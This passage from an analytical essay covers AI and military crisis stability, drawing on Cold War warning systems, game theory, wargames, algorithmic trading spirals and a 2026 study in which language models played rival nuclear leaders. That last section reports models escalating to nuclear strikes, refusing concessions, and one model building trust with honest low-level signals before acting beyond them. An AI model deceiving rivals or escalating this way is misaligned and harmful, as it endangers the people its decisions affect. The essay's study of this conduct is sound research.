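Secrecy removed more of the context. In August 1984 a KGB general explained the system to East German colleagues. Their foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, recorded the explanation in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Field officers would receive tasks based on the list of warning signs but would not see the list itself, partly to keep them from sending back stock phrases. Before reports reached the unit that tracked the signs, staff would remove anything that could identify a source. This protected spies, but it also kept readers from knowing whether three similar reports came from three spies or from one newspaper.

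The KGB wanted to transmit and evaluate these reports in real time. That would have fixed the delay but not the blood-donor story, which would only have arrived sooner. The general himself warned his hosts not to be misled by the number of signs. An AI system given the same reports might have noticed that they repeated one another, but it could not have recovered doubts that nobody had written down.

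### How near was war in 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. It had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to base new missiles in Europe. Soviet-bloc sources said one of them, the Pershing II, had a range of 2,500 km. Its range was actually 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

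That year's exercise also had new features. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, lists a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers during the wider series of exercises, a move between command posts, new procedures for releasing weapons, and slips of the tongue in which people called bomber flights nuclear "strikes". The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence flights, put air forces in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and moved some nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

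The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of the worry hard to judge. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, an earlier public study, a CIA historian also considered real fear a better explanation than propaganda. After the State Department released more documents, Kaplan wrote in *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. The documents included intelligence that the commander of the Soviet air army in Poland had ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

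Miles thinks there was no near miss. He found in archives across the former Soviet bloc that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made, and the list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. East German and Czechoslovak officers knew the exercise's script and treated it as an exercise. The Politburo didn't discuss the exercise at its first two meetings afterwards. The Soviet-bloc alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when a real attack would have been most likely. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reaches a similar conclusion from East German files. He argues that RYaN only began to operate in 1984, so it could not have raised the alarm in 1983, though he accepts that nobody has satisfactorily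 explained some of the Soviet military movements.

The disagreement may be partly about what "RYaN" refers to. The Board mostly describes a model that scored the balance of power and, by its account, was already running, while Miles and Colom Piella mainly discuss the system for sorting warning signs. Even so, the case that RYaN brought the world close to war looks weak. Miles has the better evidence on the top leaders, since a Politburo that feared an attack would surely have talked about it. His evidence is weaker on whether an accident at an air base in Poland could have started a conflict. RYaN is better evidence of how people can corrupt a warning system's inputs than of what happens when leaders act on its results.

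The West learned of the scare through a similar chain. Miles traces most of the story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Gordievsky described an urgent telegram from Moscow, but nobody has found it in the archives. Britain passed some of his reports to Washington, but did so systematically only after he defected in 1985. Later authors repeated his account and then cited one another, which made one source look like many.

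American analysts made the opposite mistake to the KGB's, if the Board is right. In 1984 they twice told the president that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The Board objected mainly to their giving only one conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and say roughly how likely it was and how bad it would be to reject it wrongly. A report in that form loses less information when someone passes it on, and an AI system could use it directly.

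### When it helps to have a person in the way

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says that he broke protocol by not telling his superiors, and so prevented a panicked retaliation. In Miles's account, the General Staff did hear about the alarm and accepted Petrov's judgement at once. If so, his decision still mattered, but it was not the only thing preventing a war.

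Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, made a similar choice during Able Archer. He saw that Soviet forces had gone on higher alert and advised against raising the American alert in response. The Board thought the officers who held back had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had warned them that the Soviets might be afraid.

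Both men were deciding how to respond to a warning, whereas the human proxies in the scenario carry information between two systems. A state could keep someone like Petrov between its AI system and its weapons and still let the system exchange messages with a rival's. These cases are therefore a strong reason to keep people in charge of the response, but weaker evidence on whether people should carry the messages. A direct channel could still undermine human control of the response if the systems exchanged messages too fast for anyone to review.

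Game theory gives a better reason for using an intermediary. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies mediators who cannot enforce a settlement. Two sides dispute a prize, and each knows its own strength but not the other's. They can either announce their strength to each other or report it privately to a mediator, who then recommends a settlement.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a war destroys 30 of it. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side always beats a weak one, and two sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 70 to a strong side against a weak one and 35 against another strong one.

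| The two sides | How often | If they talk directly | If they use a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | Even split | Even split |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 70 to the strong side, 30 to the weak | The same in five cases out of eight, an even split in three |
| Both strong | 25% | War in four cases out of five, otherwise an even split | War in half the cases, otherwise an even split |
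| **Overall risk of war** | | **20%** | **12.5%** |

When the sides talk directly, an honest weak side gets 50 against a weak rival and 30 against a strong one, for an average of 40. If it claims to be strong, it gets 70 from a weak rival. Only the risk of meeting a rival that also claims to be strong, and losing everything in a war, can deter it from lying. If four out of five such meetings end in war, lying also averages 40, which is just enough to deter it.

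The mediator needs fewer wars because it sometimes hides from a strong side that its rival is weak. A strong side that hears "split it evenly" knows only that its rival is strong with probability 4/7. Fighting would be worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 on average, the same as the even split, so the strong side has no reason to refuse. A weak side that lies now gets 70 less often, and one that tells the truth sometimes gets 50 from a strong rival. Honesty and lying both average 43.75 for the weak side, even though two strong sides now fight only half the time.

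This depends on the mediator keeping secrets, which simple forms of direct communication rule out, as Hörner and colleagues point out. In an early version of the paper, from 2011, they found that a mediator helps when the conflict is intense or when there is a lot the sides don't know about each other, and they attributed the benefit to imprecise reporting. Both conditions could easily hold between rival AI powers. The argument therefore counts against premise 5, at least if a direct channel means each system tells the other everything it knows.

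This is a weak defence of ordinary human proxies, however. A's analyst works for A, so B has no reason to confide in him. A mediator must be independent of both sides, and both must believe that it will follow its rule. The theory doesn't require the mediator to be a person. A mediator also can't help in the simpler game over the strait, where a weak B gains by claiming to be strong and risks nothing, so it would lie to a mediator too.

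### How isolated would the systems really be?

A system without an official channel to its rival can still get information about it in other ways, most importantly from sensors. With the kind of data that Maven already takes in, A's system could have detected the movement of B's aircraft directly. Direct monitoring may also have helped in 1983. Soviet officers monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's network for releasing nuclear weapons, and, according to Miles, one later told interviewers that they expected to recognise a real order. The Soviets also had an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no sign of preparations for war.

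A second independent source is much better than a second link in a chain. Suppose A has the spy's report and an independent sensor reading of B's strength, each right 80% of the time, and offers 50 only if both indicate that B is strong. War then follows in 14.4% of disputes. This is far fewer than the 40% when an analyst retells the spy's report, but more than the 8% with the spy alone, because A goes back to its original estimate and gambles on the low offer when the two sources disagree. The extra information raises A's average from 62.8 to 64.4, while B bears the losses from the additional wars. A third independent source would reduce the risk of war to about 4%.

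Sensors are good at showing what a rival has done but usually reveal little about why, which text may help explain. A language model learns from an enormous amount of public writing, which can include a rival's military doctrine, speeches and news, such as the Chinese military site's article on Maven. But this is still human reporting, though from more people, and it includes their propaganda and mistakes. It also contains nothing written after the developer collected it, unless someone supplies newer documents. A state that knows its rivals will train models on public text can plant false material in it.

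A can also study the rival's models directly. If companies in B's country sell access to a chatbot, A's analysts can test it on thousands of invented crises and see how it tends to respond. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, A can run the model on its own computers without revealing its questions to B. DeepSeek, whose work Chinese researchers have used for military simulations, has released the weights of its main models, so American analysts could rehearse a crisis with one of them.

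Such a copy might show A that B's system tends to move exposed aircraft out of range, which would have made the harmless explanation more believable. But B's defence ministry may have trained its version further, and it will have given the system secret intelligence and its own instructions. B's leaders may also reject what the system recommends. A's analysts could trust their copy too much, and B could change the real system overnight and the copy would not show the change.

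## What rival systems can learn from each other's actions

Without a channel to B, A's system has to judge B mostly by what B does. An action is better evidence than a statement only if B would have acted differently with different intentions. Moving the aircraft inland fails this test, because B might do the same before starting a war.

### When an action is convincing

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a bluffer would lose too much by copying it. Suppose B holds an island in the strait and A is considering seizing it. If A seizes it, B can give the island up or fight. If B fights, it loses 15 and has an even chance of keeping the island. A resolute B values the island at 50, so fighting is worth 10 on average (half of 50, minus 15). An irresolute B values it at 20, so fighting is worth −5 on average and B would rather give the island up. A would stay away if it knew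 B would fight, but it can't tell whether B is resolute.

| | Resolute B | Irresolute B |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps away | 50 | 20 |
| A seizes the island | 10 (B fights) | 0 (B gives way) |
| B's gain from convincing A that it would fight | 40 | 20 |

B could try to convince A that it is resolute by sending a fleet to the island. B bears this sunk cost whatever happens next. If the deployment costs 10, both kinds of B would pay it to keep A away, so A learns nothing from seeing the ships. If it costs between 20 and 40, only a resolute B would pay, so A can infer from the ships that B is resolute.

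This works because the resolute B has more to gain from being believed. Suppose instead that both kinds of B value the island at 50, but the irresolute B would lose 40 in a war instead of 15. It would give way if attacked, so convincing A is worth 50 to it and still only 40 to the resolute B. No sunk cost can then show A which kind of B it faces, because the irresolute B would accept any sunk cost that the resolute B would.

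B could also tie its hands, which means arranging to lose something if it backs down later. If B's president promises on television to defend the island, he'll lose support at home if he gives it up. Suppose that loss is worth 10 to B. Even the B that values the island at 20 would now rather fight, for −5, than give way, for −10. A can't tell from the promise which B it faces, but it no longer needs to know, since either would fight. B also loses nothing by promising if A keeps away, whereas it loses 30 on the fleet even when the fleet succeeds. But A may miss the promise or not believe it, and then even the B that values the island at only 20 has to fight a war over it.

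### Signals about AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 study for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition fits tying hands better than sunk costs, since money already spent is gone either way. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, and can sink costs by building expensive test facilities. The study also covers two less familiar kinds of signal, installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due in the future, such as the cost of accounting for the chips in data centres. A sender pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them later, depending on how it behaves. The study's example is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

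Most of these signals would show A that B is careful with AI. That would be useful to know after an accident, but it is weak evidence about whether B would fight for the island.

A country with a growing lead in AI has to prove something harder, that it will never use the lead to destroy its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that sunk costs, which are sacrifices made up front, are poorly suited to this. An aggressive leader gains more from being left alone than a restrained one does, because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained leader would make, just as the bluffer, who would lose more in a war, would sacrifice more than the resolute B.

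Nobody abroad could punish a dominant state for breaking a public promise, as Delaney argued about treaties, and its own voters may not want to if their country benefits. Rivals also can't be sure that the state's current good intentions will last, since governments change and power may change the people who hold it.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the situation governments are likely to face. Rivals may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, or that the United States is about to get it. A modest signal could then be enough to keep them from attacking.

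### Ordered, automatic or accidental

A signal that involves risk or loss for the sender is informative only if someone chose to accept that risk or loss. AI makes it harder to tell whether anyone did. When B's fleet sails, B's leaders may have ordered it, a program may have followed a standing rule, or something may have gone wrong.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is resolute, and that sending the fleet costs so much that B's leaders would order it only if they were resolute. If the leaders make the decision, the fleet's arrival proves their resolve. Now suppose B has put an AI system in charge of naval readiness, and in half of all crises the system would send the fleet whether or not the leaders thought the island worth the cost. In 100 crises, A would see 40 fleets from a resolute B, which always sends one, and 30 from an irresolute B. Seeing the fleet would therefore raise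 A's estimate from 40% to 57%, rather than to 100%, even though the deployment is just as expensive for B. A could correct for this if it knew the system's rule for sending the fleet, but navies have good reasons to keep such rules secret.

The dispute over the strait began when A's drone hit B's survey ship. The damage would look much the same whether an operator ordered the strike, the software mistook the ship for a threat, or the drone had a fault. Even if A convinced B that the strike was a mistake, B might still retaliate. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving when an AI-directed system makes a mistake than when a human does. They may retaliate mostly to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. If so, A could make retaliation more likely by truthfully explaining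 that its software was to blame.

Observers can also attribute an act to the wrong actor. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by an American company, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go, and the program reached superhuman strength. According to work that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state.

The observers in these examples are human, and a machine may make different mistakes. Burgess Laird argues in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat a lull that the other side meant as an opening for talks as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. A's system misread a defensive move in a similar way.

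Designers will probably make warning systems sound the alarm even at a low probability of attack, because a missed attack is so much worse than a false alarm. A system could therefore sound the alarm over a new military deployment even if its training on past events, which include many deployments and very few wars, reasonably leads it to rate the deployment as probably harmless.

Automation can also make behaviour more predictable than a nervous captain's. If a drone always turns the same way when it meets another vessel, the other side's software can learn the pattern without receiving any message. Breaking Defense reported on a game about encounters between uncrewed American and Chinese craft, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American policy institutes. The experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new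 safety rules for such craft even if China rejected or broke them.

### Do automated threats convince people?

Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would be close to suicide and the leader who makes them can still back down. A leader could in principle give up the option of backing down by handing the decision to a computer.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether handing the launch decision to an AI system would make a threat more convincing. Their British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin was threatening to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Putin kept the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russia's sensors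 detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed likelier that Russia would carry it out | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
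| Made people less willing to defy it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Seemed likelier to cause an accidental launch | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, 42% to 47% supported defying him, depending on the version. The second experiment was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Because so few members of Parliament took part, each read both versions, in random order.

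Automation made the politicians less willing to resist, even though they did not think it made the threat more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer in the middle of a crisis, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The evidence that automation makes threats more believable therefore comes from the public, who would not be making the decision.

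In the experiments, respondents learned from their own intelligence agencies that the threat was real. A real government would have to find out whether the system was on, whether it worked and whether anyone could still override it. A leader who claimed to have given up control but secretly kept an off switch would not be committed to carrying out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target may back down even if it only suspects that the system is active, but their experiments did not vary how sure people were.

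The Soviet "dead hand" shows how hard this would be to establish. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system monitored for radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion, then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a human still made the final decision. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders usually avoid limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate, and Singer makes a similar argument about nuclear launch.

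### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues looked at conventional weapons in the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They ran a wargame set in a future East Asia, with China on one side and the United States, Japan and South Korea on the other. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons and AI advisers. Junichi Fukuda described the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute.

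China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser, but the ship was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. Next, on its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.

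China then became more aggressive. It used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew with some damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

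RAND explained the escalation partly by who made decisions and who was in danger. On the allied side, people made most of the decisions and machines took most of the risks. This arrangement leaves time to think and gives a side less reason for revenge. China did the reverse. Its opponents could not interpret its AI's orders, and when it lost a submarine, it lost the crew too. The drawback of the allied approach was that it let China choose when to escalate.

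RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but Fukuda's account contains little evidence of this. The decisive steps seem to have come from a disagreement about how much the loss of uncrewed vehicles mattered, which China could have misjudged without any AI. China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft was low-risk because nobody died, but the allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine.

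RAND also found that players changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. A rival can't see a software setting from outside, so in a real crisis this would work only if someone announced the change and the rival believed them. Another RAND finding was that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, as the island example would predict. Even an irresolute B could easily risk a few robot boats, so sending them shows less resolve than risking sailors.

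A single game is weak evidence for any of this. Another set of players might not have tried the strange blockade, and no second group played the same crisis without autonomous weapons for comparison. The weapons were imaginary, so they behaved as people in 2020 supposed they would. The game is a plausible example of how two sides might misunderstand each other, but not a good estimate of how often that would happen.

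### When players don't know the rival's AI

*Algorithmic Stability* describes games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional nuclear power called Green. Purple, another nuclear power, was in a dispute with Green's ally, Orange. CSIS randomly assigned players to one of two rooms, which differed only in what players knew about Purple's AI. In one room, the intelligence briefing described how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. In the other, players knew that Purple had AI systems but not what they could do.

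Purple followed a script that became more violent in each round, whatever the players did. The script started with a diplomatic crisis, moved on to missile strikes on Orange that also killed four of Green's military advisers, and ended with conventional attacks on both Orange and Green.

In the first round, the two groups applied about the same amount of pressure on average but distributed it differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest actions ten times, against four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice weak signals. Players who didn't know preferred medium-strength actions, which would test how Purple reacted. They chose these 60% of the time, compared with 36% in the informed group. Each player made three choices, and the groups talked the crisis over together, so these figures reflect fewer independent judgments than they seem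 to.

The informed and uninformed players differed most clearly in the last round, and that difference was statistically significant. The informed players recommended limited strikes and hoped to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players hit harder, though still without nuclear weapons, to make up for what they didn't know. CSIS concluded that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only once fighting has begun.

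This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise that poor information makes conflict worse, and the missing information was about the rival's AI itself. But CSIS describes the known capabilities as balanced, so the informed players may have been reassured partly by learning that Purple wasn't ahead. And because Purple escalated regardless, the game could show how players responded to a war but not whether better information would have prevented one.

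CSIS also claims that its results contradict the view that AI is inherently prone to escalation. The results can't show that, because Purple had AI in both versions. Testing the claim would require a third group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS suggests for future work. With only 29 players, the games could also easily have missed a real effect.

The report says that no security dilemma appeared, but the players' discussions suggest that one was possible. The uninformed players wanted more surveillance to learn how Purple was using AI. Some feared that Purple would detect the surveillance and feel pressure to send forces of its own, but they thought the information was worth the risk. Both groups also wanted clear messages between the two governments. This supports improving contact between people more than it supports linking the machines.

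### Programs that responded only to each other

Ordinary software has already produced spirals in which each program reacted only to the other's visible output. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit fly development, listed on Amazon for over a million dollars each. He worked out the cause by watching the prices change. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program then set its price at about 1.27 times that new price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered.

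Each cycle multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27. At that rate, a price of $100 would pass $20 million in less than eight weeks. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93 before someone intervened, then fell to about $106.

The sellers' pricing was so regular that an outsider could recover both formulas from a few days of prices, so neither seller lacked information about the other. The spiral continued because neither program had a rule for checking whether a price made sense. A communication channel between them would not have helped unless they also had a reason to use it. The example also shows that a spiral can happen without machine speed, since these prices changed only once a day.

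The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much faster. As Schwartz and Horowitz note, automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Two US regulators traced much of it to a program selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The selling program treated high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, when much of it was the same contracts changing hands.

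Someone may also have been deceiving the programs. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would misjudge demand. Prosecutors said this contributed to the crash, though economists dispute how much. A state that knew how a rival's system responded to troop movements could try to mislead it with fake deployments.

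The crash was easier to stop and reverse than a war would be. The futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No authority above A and B can halt their forces, and nobody can undo the sinking of a submarine. The booksellers' losses were even easier to reverse, since they could change the price. These cases are good evidence that simple programs can drive one another to results nobody wants, but weak evidence about how often armed forces would let this go on.

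Volunteers on Wikipedia run bots, programs that make routine edits such as repairing links, and the apparent conflict between these bots was mostly an illusion. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid one another's edits during the site's first ten years. On the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, compared with three times for human editors. Some pairs kept undoing each other's work for years, and news reports described secret wars between robots.

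Later that year, Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the data to see what the bots had been doing. Most of the supposed fighting turned out to be routine maintenance, and some of it was closer to cooperation. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot updates the old links to point to the new title. If another editor later restores the original name, a second bot changes the links back. The data show the second bot undoing the first bot's work, but both bots correctly applied the same policy. Geiger and Halfaker also found some real conflicts, but they were rare.

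They could tell the difference largely because bots usually leave a short note with each edit explaining its purpose, and have no reason to lie about it.

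## Language models as opposing leaders in simulated crises

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, leaders in a crisis often have a lot to gain from lying. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Singer was partly answering this study, though Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He is more interested in how the models reason, because governments are starting to use them as advisers.

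### How the games worked

Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while Beta has a much larger army (140 divisions to 16). Alpha's leader is cautious but afraid of looking weak, and Beta's is dramatic and hard to predict. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit and were about either a test of alliances or a rising power's challenge to a declining one. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns and were about a race for minerals, a standoff over territory, a plot to overthrow the government or a warning that the rival was about to strike first.

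Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its rival's honesty, then forecast the rival's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model would do, but the action could be different. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the next turn, so a signal could build or ruin a model's reputation but couldn't warn its rival of the accompanying action in time. Each model also saw a record of its rival's last five turns and a longer-lasting record of the rival's nuclear moves that had gone far beyond its signals.

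The models chose from a ladder of 30 steps. Payne gave each step a number, which the models didn't see. Complete surrender was −95, returning all forces to their original positions was 0, and a full-scale conventional assault was 80. Announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons put a side at 125, one tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike was 450, and several were 725. Two steps threatening the enemy's cities were 850 and 950, and an all-out attack on them was 1,000.

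The side that took the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Both sides lost forces, but the scoring didn't count civilian deaths. A side could win by destroying its rival's cities, as long as the rival didn't launch in the same turn. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this set-up rewarded aggression. Payne defends it by saying that territory stands for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But that assumption leaves out Fearon's main point, that war leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. As scored, these games contained no deal that both sides would prefer to fighting, so they can't show whether the models would have found one.

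### What the 95% figure means

News reports differed on whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games or only threatened to. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave 95% as the rate of threats in its headline, but quoted Payne giving 95% as the rate of use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

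The paper contains both figures, and each refers to 20 of the 21 games. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 20 games, and at least one side reached the threshold for tactical use in 20. The only game that stayed below that threshold was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The count of nuclear use may be a little too high, though. Payne counts everything above 450 as use, including the threats at 850 and 950. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the totals also include moves that a random accident had made more violent. According to the same paper, even for the most aggressive model, at most 11% of moves counted as nuclear use. But an average game had about 31 decisions (two sides, nearly 16 turns), so a 9% chance at each decision would produce at least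 one such move in 95% of games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Action close to signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error in forecasts (points) | 85 | 97 | 149 |

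The wins exclude games between copies of the same model. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, and the rates for reaching each level are shares of those 14.

All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two were lesser moves by GPT-5.2 that accidents escalated. No model chose any of the eight concessions, the steps below zero, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move was to return to the starting positions, which the models did 45 times, or in 6.9% of moves. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, but the rules and prompts make it less surprising. A side that conceded while its rival pressed on would lose territory, and most of the prompts warned that backing down would be a disaster.

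### Signals, forecasts and deadlines

Claude seemed to build trust and then exploit it. Its moves matched its signals 84% of the time when they were low on the escalation ladder. Moves between 200 and 500 on the ladder went beyond its signals 70% of the time, and moves above 500 did so 60% of the time. Its rivals could see this record but didn't adapt.

The contrast may partly come from how Payne measured honesty. For his overall rates, he counted a signal as matching an action if the two were within 50 points. The conventional steps are close together, so a model that announced military exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as honest. The nuclear steps are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so a one-step gap between signal and action would usually count as a mismatch. If he used the same margin for the breakdown by level, Claude would look more honest at the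 bottom of the ladder than at the top even if it behaved the same way throughout.

Forecasts were fairly good on average but sometimes badly wrong. Between 6% and 11% of them, depending on the model, underestimated the rival's move by 200 points or more. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too little. GPT-5.2 also attributed Claude's tendency to go further than it had signaled to poor self-control, whereas Payne thinks it was deliberate. He calls this misreading projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed that its rival did too. It is a small example of what the Center on Long-Term Risk feared from separately developed systems.

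GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight of them, but in only one of the six games without a deadline. Against Claude, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If the two were evenly matched, a complete reversal in either direction would happen about once in 32 tries, so this one probably isn't luck.

It is harder to tell whether the deadline was the cause, because Payne didn't run the same crisis with and without one, and the crises with deadlines also had more frightening stories. He accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects, but argues that each model's behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure mattered. He suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to avoid harm by rewarding answers that human raters liked, and that this training produced restraint that lasted only until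 defeat looked certain. He can't confirm this from outside the company.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were each fighting for their government's survival. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that its rival was bluffing and forecast an all-out conventional effort for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which an accident turned into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities. Payne describes this as a model exploiting its reputation for not doing what it says. But GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was also 725, so it had announced its move truthfully. Under the game's rules, Gemini received the signal too late to act on it, and after the previous turn it might not have believed it.

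### Threats that didn't work, and trust that didn't help

The rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats as well as actual nuclear use. For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 out of 28) in another. Payne's essay about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply the 25% to actual nuclear use alone.

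Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated after 77 of them (27%). In the other 208 cases the rival either escalated or carried on as before. Payne counts these two outcomes together, so his figures show that rivals usually did not comply, but not how often they escalated. Judging whether threats made matters worse would also require knowing how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

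He also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear steps on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear steps on turn 1. With one game per pairing, these results can't show that credibility speeds up conflict in general. They do show that trust in a rival's word isn't enough to keep the peace, since the copies of Claude believed each other's threats, while the copies of GPT-5.2 believed each other's restraint.

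This counts against premise 5, much as Powell's reading of the 1930s does, because accurate information can bring war closer.

### The accidents that nobody explained

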